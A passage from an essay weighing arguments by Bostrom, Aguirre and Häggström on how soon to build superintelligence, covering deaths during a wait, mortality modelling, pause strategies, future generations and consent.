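So Bostrom's objection works only if superintelligence could get treatments to patients much faster than the tools could. If its cures took two years and the tools' cures took seven, then during a five-year wait for superintelligence, people would die between years 2 and 7 whom it could have saved, because the tools would not yet have helped anyone. Such a gap is possible, but an AI with expertise only in science might also shorten trials by inventing stronger drugs and better biomarkers. Superintelligence would have a clearer advantage in persuading regulators and organising hospitals, if people let it do those jobs.

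### Whether the benefit will still be there

Aguirre's main reply to the argument from lost lives is that building AGI too early is a far worse mistake than building it too late. In Keep the Future Human, he argues that if AGI offers an enormous benefit that tools can't, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". If they rush and fail, they could lose everything. He also points out that health innovations would be of little use if unstable AI development led to a global war or the collapse of society.

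One objection to waiting is that people who die in the meantime never benefit. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. That is about 310 million over five years, or 4% of the world's population, and more than 1.2 billion over 20 years, or about 15%. It is therefore reasonable to say that "almost everyone" would still benefit after a wait of a few years, but not after a few decades. Most people who are now middle-aged would die during a 50-year wait.

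These figures also show that Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that yields an average of 40 more years of life. The actual death rate is about 0.8%, since most people alive today are young enough to have little chance of dying soon. About a third as many people would die during a five-year wait as the model implies. The error shrinks over longer waits, as today's young people grow old.

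A single death rate also doesn't show that people with different life expectancies would prefer different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the timing formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and that a society which gives extra weight to the worst-off should move faster. For the same reason, sick people have a strong interest in good medical tools, which could help some of them without exposing everyone else to the risk.

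Aguirre's reply also assumes that waiting would make superintelligence safer. If it didn't, waiting would only lead to more deaths, and in Bostrom's basic model people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch immediately even at a 95% risk. Bostrom adds that the opportunity might not last. A pause meant to be brief could become permanent, or development could continue in secret or in less careful countries. A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that superintelligence might have helped to prevent.

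For these reasons he prefers to move quickly towards AGI and then, if necessary, pause briefly before deploying it in full, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would give researchers a real system to test, but it relies on developers being willing to stop when their product is most valuable. Aguirre would have them stop earlier and give people using tools a chance to solve the problem first.

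### Whose lives count

Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations out of the calculation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this startling, because Bostrom's earlier work on the enormous number of people who might live in the future helped to found longtermism, the view that protecting future people's interests should be a priority. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

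Haggstrom also objects that the model mostly measures people's well-being and ignores most of their other preferences. Many people care about humanity's future as well as their own, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom considers concern for relatives, but only among people alive now. He argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

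The other serious criticism concerns consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who refused. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which is a serious gap in an argument built on a comparison with surgery.

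Counting future people changes the best timing for general AI far more than any plausible medical tool would. Bostrom notes that, on this view, even very long delays can in theory be best if they make extinction less likely. A delay would deprive some people now alive of the chance of a much longer life, but extinction would also prevent all future lives. Whether medicine needs general AI therefore matters most to people who care mainly about those already alive. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would have reason to wait for a safer system even if medical tools never cured another disease.
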